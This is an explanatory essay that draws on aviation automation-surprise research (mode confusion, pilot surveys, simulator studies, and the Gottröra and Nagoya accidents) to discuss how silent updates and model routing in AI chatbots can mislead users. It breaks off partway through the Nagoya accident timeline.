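# Automation surprises in aviation and what they imply for updates to AI systems

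## How pilots and AI users learn what a system will do

An automation surprise happens when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. The term comes from research on airline cockpits in the 1990s, when computers had taken over much of the routine work of flying. Most automation surprises cause no harm, but a few have contributed to crashes. The best known are the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that pushes the nose down without a pilot's command by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Both times, MCAS acted on faulty sensor data, and Boeing had removed references to it from the pilots' manual, according to the House Committee on Transportation and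 Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

People who use AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude face a related problem. Developers change these systems while people are using them, so a habit that worked well last month may work badly this month. Aviation has spent decades working out how to tell operators that a machine will behave differently. How much that experience helps AI developers depends on how pilots and AI users each learn what their systems will do.

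### Autopilots, modes and the cockpit display

Three pieces of equipment do most of the automatic flying in an airliner. The autopilot controls pitch (nose up or down) and roll (banking left or right) by moving the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The autothrottle sets engine thrust. The flight management computer holds the flight plan, calculates efficient speeds and routes, and gives the other two their target altitudes, speeds and headings.

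Pilots can use all of this equipment or only part of it. Even in light aircraft, an autopilot can hold a heading and altitude by itself or follow a course from the navigation system, according to *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Airliners offer more choices. The targets can come from the flight management computer or from knobs that the pilots turn on a panel in front of them. Either the automation or the pilots can command the engines and control surfaces. In *Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes*, Sherry and Donnelly (2019) counted 16 combinations, because vertical guidance, lateral guidance, autopilot and autothrottle can each be on or off. They found no single display that shows pilots which combination is active.

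Automated systems in aircraft have modes, which are states that determine how a system responds to a given input or situation. An autopilot might have one mode that descends at a fixed rate and another that descends with the engines at idle, using pitch to hold the speed. The aircraft goes down in both modes, but its speed and rate of descent change differently. Pilots make some mode changes by pressing a button, but an autopilot can also change modes without a button press, as when it switches from climbing to holding level near the altitude the pilot has selected.

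Pilots see the active modes on the flight mode annunciator, a strip of abbreviations at the top of the main flight display. A sample in Sherry and Donnelly's paper includes THR IDLE (engines at idle), DES (descending on the computed path), NAV (following the programmed route) and AP1 (first autopilot on). The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, requires large airliners to have some means of indicating the current mode, along with transitions, armed modes (those waiting for a condition before they take over) and reversions (drops from one mode back into another). The position of a selector switch doesn't meet this requirement, because it shows what the pilot selected and the system may have changed modes since.

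Sherry and Donnelly describe some annunciator labels as ambiguous and point out that the main display does not directly show whether the automation is controlling the aircraft to its targets. A pilot who reads every abbreviation correctly may still have to recall what it implies for the next few minutes.

### Mental models, surprises and mode confusion

Pilots use a mental model, a working understanding of how a system behaves, to predict what it will do next. For example, a pilot who has set 10,000 feet on the panel believes the autopilot will level off there, so she leaves the controls alone as the altimeter passes 9,800. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines on procedures and training, treats monitoring as continually comparing the pilot's model of what should be happening with the instruments and mode indications, and acting when the two differ. No pilot's model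 covers all the software, but it only has to be right about the situations the pilot will meet.

When a crew's mental model of the automation is wrong, the result may be an automation surprise. Suppose a crew programs the flight management computer to begin the descent 120 miles from the airport. On their aircraft, the computer will not leave cruising altitude until someone also sets a lower altitude on the panel, and nobody has. The aircraft passes the 120-mile point and stays level, even though nothing is broken.

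In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) explained that automation surprises begin when the crew misunderstands what the automation is set up to do. This can happen after a wrong entry or after a mode change that the system makes by itself in response to its sensors and internal logic. Crews generally discover the mismatch when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through an altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then there may be little time to recover. Woods and Sarter judged the danger greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about what the system is doing and will do next is weak.

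Mode confusion is a narrower idea that means acting as if the system were in one mode when it is in another. For example, a controller might tell a crew to turn left, and the pilot turns the heading knob to the new direction. But the autopilot is following the programmed route, a mode in which that knob has no effect, so the aircraft surprises the pilot by flying straight on. If the route had happened to bend left at that moment, the pilot would have been just as confused but would not have noticed the mistake. Surprises can also occur without mode confusion, such as when a sensor fails.

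The FAA uses the term "unintended autoflight state" for any situation in which the automation guides the aircraft contrary to the pilots' wishes. According to the FAA, the term does not necessarily imply a system failure, a crew failure or a deficient design.

### Three causes of surprise

Consider one more invented case. An airliner on autopilot begins a turn well before the pilot expected it. There are at least three ways this could have come about:

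- The system changed. Engineers loaded new software the night before, and the new version starts its turns earlier.
- The pilot changed aircraft. Nobody altered anything, but until last week this pilot flew another version of the type, on which turns start later.
- An unchanged system entered an unfamiliar state. The aircraft and its software are the ones the pilot has always flown. Today there is a strong tailwind, the aircraft is covering the ground faster, and the computer starts the turn earlier to allow for a wider arc. The pilot has never seen it do so.

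A pilot may be surprised because the software changed or because the pilot never fully understood it. These surprises look identical from the pilot's seat, and writers on automation often merge them, but they call for different remedies. A notice helps when software has changed, but not when a tailwind makes unchanged software behave in a way the pilot didn't expect. That pilot needed better training or a clearer display. An accident in which an unchanged autopilot entered an obscure mode shows that gaps in a pilot's mental model can be fatal, but it is only indirect evidence about what happens after an update.

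The aviation literature covers all three causes of surprise. Woods and Sarter describe mode changes that the automation makes on its own, which put an unchanged system into a state unfamiliar to the pilot. Much of the survey and simulator research concerns such states. Regulators' training guidance covers modified aircraft and pilots who move between versions. The causes can also combine. For example, a pilot may fly a new version for months before a rare state reveals how it differs from the old one.

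### How pilots learn about differences

A pilot's formal knowledge of an aircraft begins with the type rating, a permanent endorsement on the pilot's certificate showing that they have completed the training and testing for that type. US rules require one for anyone who commands a large or jet-powered aeroplane. For ongoing reference, pilots use the flight crew operations manual, in which the manufacturer explains how the systems work and how to operate them.

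Aircraft change after they enter service, and manufacturers and regulators communicate these changes in several ways. A manufacturer can revise the manual or add a bulletin to it. It can also send airlines a service bulletin, which describes an inspection or modification and usually lets the airline decide whether to carry it out. If a regulator finds an unsafe condition, it can issue a legally binding airworthiness directive, which may require work on the aircraft, changes to pilots' procedures, or both.

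Pilots qualified on one version of an aircraft may need differences training before they fly another. The FAA grades how much they need from Level A to Level E. The definitions in the table follow the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), which replaced the 2013 edition in effect when the agency certified the 737 MAX in 2017.

| Level | Differences between the two versions | Minimum training |
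|---|---|---|
| A | Minor or self-evident, such as a radio panel in a new place | Self-study: revised manual pages, a bulletin or a handout |
| B | Differences in systems or procedures that need some instruction | A lecture, audiovisual presentation or computer-based course |
| C | "Part task" differences, which affect knowledge or skill with particular systems or procedures | Practice on a device that can train systems, such as an interactive computer trainer or a cockpit procedures trainer |
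| D | "Full task" differences, which call for several skills at once in flight | Practice on a device that reproduces flight manoeuvres in real time |
| E | Full task differences so large that only a high-fidelity setting will do | A full flight simulator or the aircraft itself |

Pilots can meet training Levels A and B by reading, but Level C requires practice. At Level A, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explained, nobody has to check that the pilot absorbed the material. Level B requires a check, but an oral or written exam or a computer self-test is enough, and the pilot need never handle the controls. Boeing aimed to keep the 737 MAX at Level B. Level E also matters to airlines because only a Level E requirement can lead the FAA to demand a separate type rating.

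The FAA lets pilots learn about differences by reading alone (Level A) only when the differences are obvious and easy to accommodate, or when they involve little or no change of procedure and would not harm safety if the pilot skipped or forgot the information. The same test can apply to any notice of a change, including outside aviation.

A panel of FAA staff, the Flight Standardization Board, assigns the levels. The manufacturer proposes the training. If tests are needed, the board selects pilots to take that training and evaluates how well they then perform. The board publishes the minimum levels, and each airline designs its own course, which must meet or exceed them. A difference that affects neither flight safety nor the knowledge and skills pilots need receives no level and requires no training. The weakness of this procedure is that it depends on someone having understood the difference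 well enough to judge it. The manufacturer, which knows the design best, supplies much of the information for that judgement.

### What can change in an AI system

A chatbot's replies depend on several layers of software, and its developer can change any of them. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine how it responds to text. The developer also writes system instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message and which might tell it to be brief or to decline certain requests. Default settings control such things as how long the model reasons before it answers. Many products also have a model router, software that selects which of several models will answer a request. The serving software runs the model on the company's chips, and a fault there can degrade the answers even when the weights have not changed.

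Here, an update is any change a developer makes to any layer of a deployed AI system that can alter the system's behaviour. A silent change is one that users are not told about. Users may have little chance of noticing either, since the product's name and interface stay the same.

AI users need no equivalent of a pilot's type rating. Developers publish release notes and documentation, but nobody has to read them or pass a test on them. Users learn nearly everything about a system while using it. When something works, they try it again with less care. They also pick up advice from colleagues and the internet, and sometimes ask the chatbot about itself, which is unreliable. Pilots also learn partly on the job. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that courses taught the basic modes and left pilots to "learn the rest of the system on the line".

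AI users also get poorer feedback than pilots. A pilot can see on the altimeter that an aircraft has failed to descend, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer may read just like a right one. Chatbots usually generate replies with some randomness, so an unchanged system can answer the same question differently, and a user who notices something odd cannot easily tell whether the system has changed.

The causes of surprise in aviation also apply to AI. A developer may change the system, a user may switch to another model, or an unchanged model may get a kind of request the user has never tried. A router, which chooses the model that answers each request, makes these cases harder to tell apart. If it sends Tuesday's question to a smaller model than Monday's, a different model answers even though nobody has updated anything. For the user, this is closest to a mode change in a cockpit, but unless the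 product displays which model replied, the user has no equivalent of the cockpit display that shows the active mode.

An update can harm people who rely on a system even if it raises the system's average accuracy. Suppose an AI adviser answers 90 of 100 recurring questions correctly and its successor answers 94. The new version might have corrected 9 of the 10 old errors while getting 5 of the 90 old successes wrong (85 + 9 = 94). Each of those five is a negative flip, a case the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. If users had stopped checking the answers to those questions, the new version will mislead them. A compatible update avoids this by staying right in the cases where users had learned to rely on the old version. Compatibility therefore depends on people's habits as much as on the software, because a negative flip does less damage where users were still checking.

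Businesses that build products on a model can often put off the problem through version pinning, which lets them keep using a fixed, dated version after newer ones appear, until the developer retires it. People who use the ordinary chat application mostly get whatever version the developer is currently serving. Even when a version is pinned, the software that serves the model may change.

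## Studies of what surprises pilots in automated cockpits

Researchers have studied automation surprises since the 1980s through questionnaires, simulator flights and incident reports. Nearly all of these studies looked at systems that stayed the same while pilots were learning and using them. The findings are still relevant to updates because they show how much a system can confuse pilots even when it has not changed.

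### Surveys of airline pilots

In 1986 and 1987, Earl Wiener surveyed volunteer pilots of the Boeing 757, an early "glass cockpit" airliner with electronic displays and a highly automated flight management system. That system consists of the flight management computer and the keyboards, screens and autopilot panel pilots use with it. About 55% of the pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. About 20% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods (1993) reported these figures in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, which explored Wiener's questions with pilots of the Boeing 737-300.

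Ratings like these show that pilots feel surprised, but not what surprised them. They may also reflect general opinions about automation. *A Longitudinal Study of Automation Skill Acquisition in the Airbus A320 Aircraft* reports that when researchers partly repeated Wiener's survey at American Airlines, hands-on experience had only a slight influence on pilots' attitudes. Those attitudes followed the pilots' wider beliefs more closely.

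Sarter and Woods put Wiener's two statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline and also asked them to describe as many surprises as they could. They sent the questionnaire to 887 pilots, and 135 replied. Of these, 67% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes or features they did not understand. Both figures may be too high, since pilots who had surprises to report had more reason to reply. Earlier experience with a glass cockpit seemed to help, though only 19 respondents had any. Of those 19, 42% said the automation still surprised them, compared with 72% of the other respondents.

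The largest group of descriptions concerned vertical navigation (VNAV), a mode in which the computer calculates and flies a climb or descent. In 25 reports, pilots wrote that they could not picture the calculated path and so could not anticipate what the aircraft would do to stay on it. In nine more, VNAV did not start the descent at the planned point.

One crew reported a surprise that began when air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They did not change the cruising altitude in the computer, and when they reached the point for starting down, the aircraft stayed level. By the time they worked out why, the speed had dropped from 280 knots to 190. They then started the descent, and the computer commanded 6,000 feet per minute to get back down to its path. The aircraft accelerated to its maximum speed, and the rapid descent set off an alert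 at air traffic control.

Another 28 reports described mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most involved vertical speed mode, in which the autopilot holds a rate of climb or descent chosen by the pilot. If that rate takes the airspeed out of its permitted range, the system switches to another mode, which can change the rate dramatically. Pilots found these changes hard to follow on the displays.

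In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises per year on average, rarely with serious consequences. The survey asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" De Boer and Dekker (2017) analysed the same answers in *Models of Automation Surprise* and found that 90% of the surprises had not led to an undesired aircraft state and only one had damaged an aircraft. They expected each pilot to have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

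Joris Field surveyed 145 airline pilots and found an average of two mode confusion events per pilot per year, most often involving VNAV, according to Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*. Field's lower figure makes sense, because mode confusion is only one kind of automation surprise. Both estimates depend on pilots' memories, so neither can include confusion that a pilot never noticed.

### Gaps that pilots did not know they had

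Sarter and Woods watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300, sitting in on 15 three-hour simulator sessions. Crews had largely mastered the basics, such as entering data in the correct format, within the first three sessions of the course. In later sessions, their mistakes and questions concerned how the parts of the system worked together. For example, pilots might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff but be unable to use that knowledge when they had to abort a takeoff.

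Sarter and Woods then based a simulator experiment on the difficulties they had found. Twenty pilots each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline, and six were about to finish part of their training for it. During quiet moments, the researchers asked the pilots what they expected the automation to do next or how they would handle a hypothetical problem.

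Routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, caused difficulty for fewer than six of the 20 pilots. Unusual situations were much harder. One question was about abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots. The autothrottle drives the thrust levers towards takeoff power until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, so if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out this step, and only three of those realised their mistake when the researchers asked about it directly. One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting the autothrottle was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

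The researchers also asked pilots how to leave approach mode, in which the autopilot follows radio beams down towards the runway. A crew might need to do this quickly to avoid another aircraft. Only three pilots knew all three ways of doing it. Seven could not name any, and another seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that would not.

Later in the approach, the researchers cut off the glideslope, the beam that guides the descent. Its indicator and the guidance bars vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at that display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing an indication may be a poor way to signal a failure.

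Experience helped with some of these problems. Nine of the 14 experienced pilots knew what would happen if they set too steep a rate of climb, but none of the six trainees did. Five of the trainees, but only two of the experienced pilots, at some point entered new targets and forgot to engage a mode that would use them. Experience helped less with approach mode. Five experienced pilots and three trainees engaged it without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

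Some pilots had not known about these gaps. One commented, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggested that pilots can go years without noticing a gap if they stick to a few familiar methods, so surveys probably understate the problem. Their experiment shows that a pilot can operate a system competently every day while misunderstanding how it works. It cannot give a better estimate than surveys of how often surprises happen in service, because Sarter and Woods chose situations likely to expose misunderstandings.

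These results came from a single Boeing design. The Airbus A320 had more autonomous automation, and Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, tested pilots on it in a simulated full flight. The pilots still made mode errors and were surprised by the automation. The A320 also seemed to create more opportunities for pilots to step in late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. Sarter and Woods thought the automation's greater autonomy and the closer links between its parts might be responsible. On the 737, a surprise often began with something a pilot had done or forgotten to do, such as leaving an old altitude in the computer. When the automation acts without such a prompt, the pilot has less reason to check it at that moment.

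Pilots can also miss a wrong mode when they are supposed to be watching for trouble. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) asked 12 airline pilots to fly simulated landing approaches using a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter switched on vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft began to descend too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice the fast descent until the aircraft was well off its proper path.

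One possible reason pilots miss mode changes is that they are not looking at the mode display. A pilot told Woods and Sarter that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it". Another possible reason is "looking-but-not-seeing", in which a person looks at an indication without taking in what it means. De Boer and Dekker cite several studies that identified this, including one published in 2007 by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, which tracked the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots.

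### Explaining the automation after the fact

In the simulator, pilots had to notice and interpret what the automation was doing while flying. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe removed those demands by using a questionnaire to ask 202 airline pilots why a properly working system had behaved unexpectedly. Each pilot received three of five scenarios and could offer as many explanations as they liked. The researchers accepted any explanation that identified a plausible cause, even if it left out some steps. They analysed 178 questionnaires.

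| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the localizer (the radio beam aligned with the runway) instead of turning onto it | The angle was too sharp for the autopilot to complete the turn in time | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | The autopilot had already begun capturing the old altitude and was not responding to new selections | 49% |
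| Flew straight ahead after takeoff although the pilot had selected a turn | The system does not allow turns until the aircraft reaches a certain height | 48% |
| Did not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route, so the computer kept the last valid heading | 29% |
| Missed altitude restrictions during a programmed descent | The computer's calculations, which pilots cannot see, depend on the aircraft's position, height and speed | 21% |

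The paper's abstract puts the range at 19% to 86%, but those figures match numbers of pilots in its results table, not percentages.

Mauro and colleagues concluded that pilots understood the automation less well as it became more complex. The localizer case was easiest because a pilot flying by hand can overshoot the beam for the same reasons, whereas nothing in manual flying resembles an autopilot that stops responding to a new altitude. The two hardest cases required knowledge of how the flight management computer stores and uses data. This pattern is plausible but rests on only five scenarios, which the researchers ranked by complexity when discussing the results.

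The quality of pilots' explanations was not related to their rank, their flight hours or the source of their automation training. Captains averaged 10,854 flight hours and first officers 2,418. Sarter and Woods had found that experience helped with some tasks, perhaps because pilots can learn what to do in a situation without learning why it works. Most pilots in the questionnaire study thought they knew the automation reasonably well, and only eight rated their knowledge as "small" or "very small".

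### Surprises in incident reports

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of incident reports from pilots and others, for events in 2012 involving airline automation. They found 558 reports, of which 234 described a surprise.

In 64% of these surprises, the aircraft's position or speed had changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half of all the surprises happened during arrival and approach, and only 13% during cruise. Crews are busy near an airport, and controllers often give them new instructions. Crews can make mistakes when they change modes and reprogram the route under time pressure, and these changes may also reveal errors they made earlier in the flight.

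Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases. Pilots' own actions triggered 66% of these surprises, but few of those actions were simply unprompted mistakes. In about half of the pilot-triggered cases, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in another fifth they were dealing with equipment trouble. The automation or another aircraft system apparently triggered 24% of the 213 surprises, although the reports rarely contained enough information to confirm a malfunction.

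Pilots were usually the first to detect the problem, but controllers noticed it first in 63% of the cases where an aircraft strayed from its intended course. In the 200 events with enough detail to tell how crews recovered, they took manual control in 45% and used some level of automation in the rest.

These percentages cover only the surprises that pilots chose to report, which may differ from those they did not report. They also exclude cases in which the pilot never learned that anything had gone wrong.

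### Too much trust, or the wrong mental model?

Researchers disagree about why automation surprises pilots. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed these surprises to overtrust. According to De Boer and Dekker's summary, an operator who has seen automation work reliably comes to trust it too much and pays less attention to information that would reveal a problem. This complacency can grow as long as nothing goes wrong. The operator then loses track of the situation, and even one clear failure may greatly reduce their trust. On this view, the remedy is to make people more resistant to complacency.

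Woods, Sarter, Dekker and others trace automation surprises to a mismatch between the pilot's mental model and the automation that stays hidden until the aircraft behaves strangely. In 2016, Rankin, Woltjer and Field described how pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding, then have to revise it when the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. They proposed training crews with scenarios that contain ambiguous and conflicting information.

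A pilot with a poor mental model may also be paying too little attention, so the two explanations overlap. A mode error requires both a person who loses track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes. Woods and Sarter objected to treating the pilot's error as the explanation, and thought blaming the designer instead was equally unhelpful. They wanted investigators to examine how design, training and working conditions had made the error likely.

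De Boer and Dekker used the survey of Dutch pilots to test the two accounts. They reasoned that if overtrust caused surprises, a surprise would reduce trust considerably. Pilots would often learn of the problem from an alarm or a colleague, and would attribute it to excessive trust or poor awareness of the situation. If mistaken mental models caused surprises, trust would not necessarily fall, and pilots would usually discover the mismatch themselves and attribute it to gaps in their knowledge.

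The researchers concluded that the results favoured the mental-model account on every point. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said it had not changed their trust in the automation, and only 9% reported a large reduction. Among the 176 who said how they discovered the problem, 89% noticed it themselves, 7% were warned by an alerting system, and 5% were told by the other pilot.

The evidence on causes is less clear. Pilots could choose several causes, and for 63% of the surprises they chose "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker counted these answers as misunderstandings. They argued that real faults are rare because aircraft systems go through demanding certification, and that a pilot may call something a malfunction when the system is working as designed. This is probably true of many cases, but they did not check this in the survey. Some of the malfunctions may have been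 real, since aircraft systems apparently set off 24% of the explained surprises in the incident reports.

Pilots may have blamed overtrust about as often as lack of knowledge. De Boer and Dekker report that pilots cited lack of knowledge in 19% of cases and overtrust in 12%, but the 12% is a share of all 315 causes that pilots selected. Pilots cited overtrust for 38 of the 180 surprises, or 21%. The 19% is comparable to this 21% if it is also a share of surprises, as the 63% for malfunctions is.

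The other two results are also consistent with the overtrust account. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots may remember noticing a problem themselves because it protects their self-esteem. They also note that researchers have not established a strong link between how much people say they trust automation and how poorly they monitor it. An account based on attention could therefore be right even if pilots' reported trust hardly changed.

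The survey supports the idea that many surprises come from misunderstanding, but it does not rule out overtrust as a contributor. This matters because a pilot who has stopped checking the automation out of overtrust may miss even a clear explanation or display.

### Proposals for displays and training

Woods and Sarter considered the existing mode displays crude and doubted that minor adjustments would help much. Telling pilots to watch the displays more closely was also generally ineffective. They recommended displays that draw attention to changes, show what the automation will do next, and let a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance. Their model was the moving map, because it shows a crew where the programmed route will take them. A similar picture of the aircraft's vertical path might make VNAV easier to follow, although they expected it to be harder to design.

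They warned against adding an alarm for every surprise discovered. Too many signals would distract crews, and a signal that sounded whenever the automation was active would often be uninformative. They preferred warnings that began when the automation was having difficulty or nearing its limits, and then increased gradually. They wanted designers to test prototypes with crews before putting the designs into service.

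Trippe and Mauro also called for displays of the predicted flight path, since many surprises in the reports they studied came from programming errors that went unnoticed until the aircraft was well off course. They suggested changing some air traffic control procedures so that crews would have fewer unnecessary instructions to enter during arrival and approach.

Mauro and colleagues argued that airlines should teach pilots more than the steps of each procedure. They wanted pilots to know, for every mode, what it controls, what data it uses, what its current target is, and what it will do when it reaches or misses that target. Pilots would not need to understand the engineering in detail. A pilot who knew these four things about VNAV, for example, would be more likely to predict a late descent than one who had memorised which buttons to press.

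### When software versions differed

Three slightly different versions of the flight management software were in use during Sarter and Woods's survey of 737-300 pilots. The survey therefore came close to testing what happens when a familiar system changes, although none of these studies was designed to do so.

Pilots sent in 54 reports about problems entering data, compared with 38 about how VNAV worked and calculated its path. Sarter and Woods linked the data-entry problems to differences between software versions. Most often, the pilot was trying to enter a new crossing restriction, the altitude at which an aircraft must pass a certain point. The three versions required different formats and procedures, so the computer could reject an entry that would have worked on another version. The screen then displayed "Invalid Entry", which did not help the pilot find the correct format. This often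 happened when the pilot was short of time, and it sometimes contributed to the aircraft violating an altitude restriction.

Most pilots in the simulator had no difficulty with routine tasks such as entering a crossing restriction. The reports therefore suggest that even a small software difference can cause errors in a well-practised action. They cannot show how much of the trouble came from updates and how much from moving between aircraft with different versions. Sarter and Woods did not compare the same pilots before and after a change, or report what the airline had told the pilots about the differences. They concluded that designers and operators should take these effects into account when managing software changes.

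## Accidents before the 737 MAX: Gottröra, Nagoya and San Francisco

Most of the automation surprises that pilots describe in surveys and incident reports end harmlessly. Surprises at Gottröra in Sweden in 1991, Nagoya in Japan in 1994 and San Francisco in 2013 ended in accidents. Nobody had changed the automation on any of these aircraft shortly before the accident, but the investigators learned much about where pilots' expectations come from and how knowledge of a system can fail to reach the people who fly with it. Before the Nagoya accident, the manufacturer had offered a software change that addressed the problem, but the airline had not yet installed it.

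### Gottröra, 1991: a system the airline did not know about

On the morning of 27 December 1991, a Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) jet took off from Stockholm for Copenhagen with 129 people on board. It was an MD-81, a McDonnell Douglas airliner with two engines on the fuselage behind the wings. Very cold fuel in the wing tanks had caused clear ice to form on top of the wings overnight, and the ground crew had not removed all of it. As the aircraft lifted off, ice broke loose and went into both engines, bending some of the fan blades.

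The damage was limited, but 25 seconds after the captain raised the nose for takeoff, the right engine began to surge. In a surge, the compressor can no longer hold back the high-pressure air behind it, and the air bursts forward through the engine. The crew felt bangs and jerks like heavy braking. Surging usually stops if the pilot reduces thrust far enough, and the captain pulled the right throttle back a little. He had reason to expect it to stay there, because during takeoff the MD-81's autothrottle stops moving the throttles at 60 knots and holds them in place until someone selects a different thrust setting. Nobody had selected one.

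A system called Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR) had already ended that hold. According to the Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993), ATR exists because some airlines cut thrust soon after takeoff to reduce noise. If one engine fails during such a climb, ATR increases the thrust of the other. It detects a failure and activates when the engines' pressure ratios (a measure of thrust) differ by at least 0.25 and their fan speeds by at least 7%. The first surge produced differences of 0.286 and 19.4%. One second later, the autothrottle switched to the thrust setting for an abandoned landing, which was higher and rose further as the aircraft climbed.

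The autothrottle always moves both throttles together, so ATR also increased thrust on the surging engine. The right throttle had already crept forward by about 7% of its range when the captain pulled it back by about 10%, which left it only 3% below its original position. It began to advance again as soon as he let go. The board could not establish whether a full 10% reduction would have stopped the surging.

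The left engine started to surge 39 seconds after the right one, and the pilots never noticed. Both engines then failed within two seconds of each other, at a height of about 3,200 feet. The board concluded that they would probably have kept running if the pilots had reduced thrust enough on the right engine and left the other one alone. The crew glided down through cloud towards a field. The plane hit trees that tore off most of its right wing, and the landing broke the fuselage into three pieces, but everyone survived.

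Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR) had no warning light of its own. When it activated, one abbreviation replaced another on the flight mode annunciator, a different button lit up on the thrust panel, and the throttles moved. The pilots noticed none of this while trying to read shaking engine instruments whose values were changing rapidly.

The pilots could not have been looking for it, because the board found that no one at SAS knew about ATR. Two manuals that every operator of the aircraft was obliged to know described the function, but under headings that gave little hint of its importance. The flight manual approved by the FAA described it under noise-abatement procedures that SAS did not use. McDonnell Douglas's flight crew operating manual described it under selecting the takeoff mode of the autopilot and flight director (the guidance bars on the pilots' displays). Neither manual used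 the name "Automatic Thrust Restoration" until 1992. SAS pilots used the airline's own handbook, which was adapted from the manufacturer's manual but omitted ATR. The manual that McDonnell Douglas used for test flights of newly built aircraft also omitted it.

The board thought that SAS should have noticed ATR by studying the manuals carefully enough, and should have trained its pilots on it. In the later case of MCAS, by contrast, Boeing removed references to the system from the pilots' manual. But the description of ATR did not help the SAS crew, because it appeared under a procedure their airline never used.

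The cause of this surprise is hard to classify. The captain had qualified on the aircraft in 1990, when ATR was already standard equipment, so nothing changed while he was flying it. For him, an unchanged system entered a state he did not know existed. But ATR was itself an addition to the design. The FAA approved the MD-81 in 1980 and ATR in 1983. SAS received aircraft with the new function but did not take in the description of it, so its pilots did not learn about it.

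The FAA also did not foresee, when it approved ATR, that an engine surge could trigger the system and that the system could then make the surge worse. In April 1992 it issued an airworthiness directive that added a warning to the flight manual and instructions for handling a surge during takeoff, starting with disconnecting the autothrottle.

The SAS checklist for engine surging already began with the same step, followed by reducing thrust on the affected engine. A crew that followed it would have stopped ATR from moving the throttles, even if they had never heard of ATR. The first officer took out the checklist, but nobody consulted it. In a simulator trial, reaching the first step took about as long as the engines had lasted. SAS had not required pilots to memorise the steps or practise them in a simulator.

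The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigation, thought the Swedish investigators had been too lenient with the crew. In a letter printed with the report, its representative Thomas Haueter pointed out that the first officer had recognised the surge, as had two SAS pilots travelling as passengers. Reducing power was the well-known response, and he thought the crew's failure to reduce it enough had contributed to the accident. He also saw no support for the finding that SAS did not know about ATR, since the manuals supplied with the aircraft described it. The manuals show that SAS could have known about ATR, which the Swedish board accepted, but not that anyone there did. His criticism of the crew is stronger, although the simulator trial suggests they would have had to act from memory.

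The board attributed the accident mainly to SAS's failure to make sure the wings were clear of ice, rather than to ATR. The airline had repeatedly warned its staff about this danger. A bulletin to pilots in December 1988 described clear ice as the greatest current threat to flight safety. Another, two months before the crash, made captains responsible for a hands-on check of the upper wing, and a third followed three weeks before the crash. The mechanic that morning climbed a ladder and felt the front of the left wing, but the ice was further back, and he had no equipment for reaching it safely. The first officer, who had finished his training on the type the month before, said afterwards that the training had not made him realise how serious the problem was. SAS had warned its staff about the ice but not about ATR, and neither the pilots nor the mechanic were in a position to deal with what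 happened.

### Nagoya, 1994: pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R from Taipei was approaching Nagoya in good weather with 271 people on board. The first officer was flying by hand, with the autothrottle on, while the captain monitored. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever, which puts the aircraft into go-around mode, used for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The go lever is just below the thrust lever knob, and pilots operate it by moving their fingers in the same direction as when reducing thrust. Engine power rose, and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path.

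Going around would have been safe and routine, but the crew decided to continue the landing. The aircraft crashed beside the runway 100 seconds later, killing 264 people. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders.

| Seconds after the go lever | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5–7 | The captain tells the first officer that he has triggered the go lever, and to "disengage it" |
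| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which start in go-around mode |
| 13–31 | The first officer pushes the control wheel forward while the autopilot moves the horizontal stabilizer almost to its nose-up limit |
| 25 and 40 | The captain points out that the aircraft is still in go-around mode |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots, but the stabilizer stays where it is |
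| 52 | An automatic protection against stalling increases thrust, which pushes the nose up |
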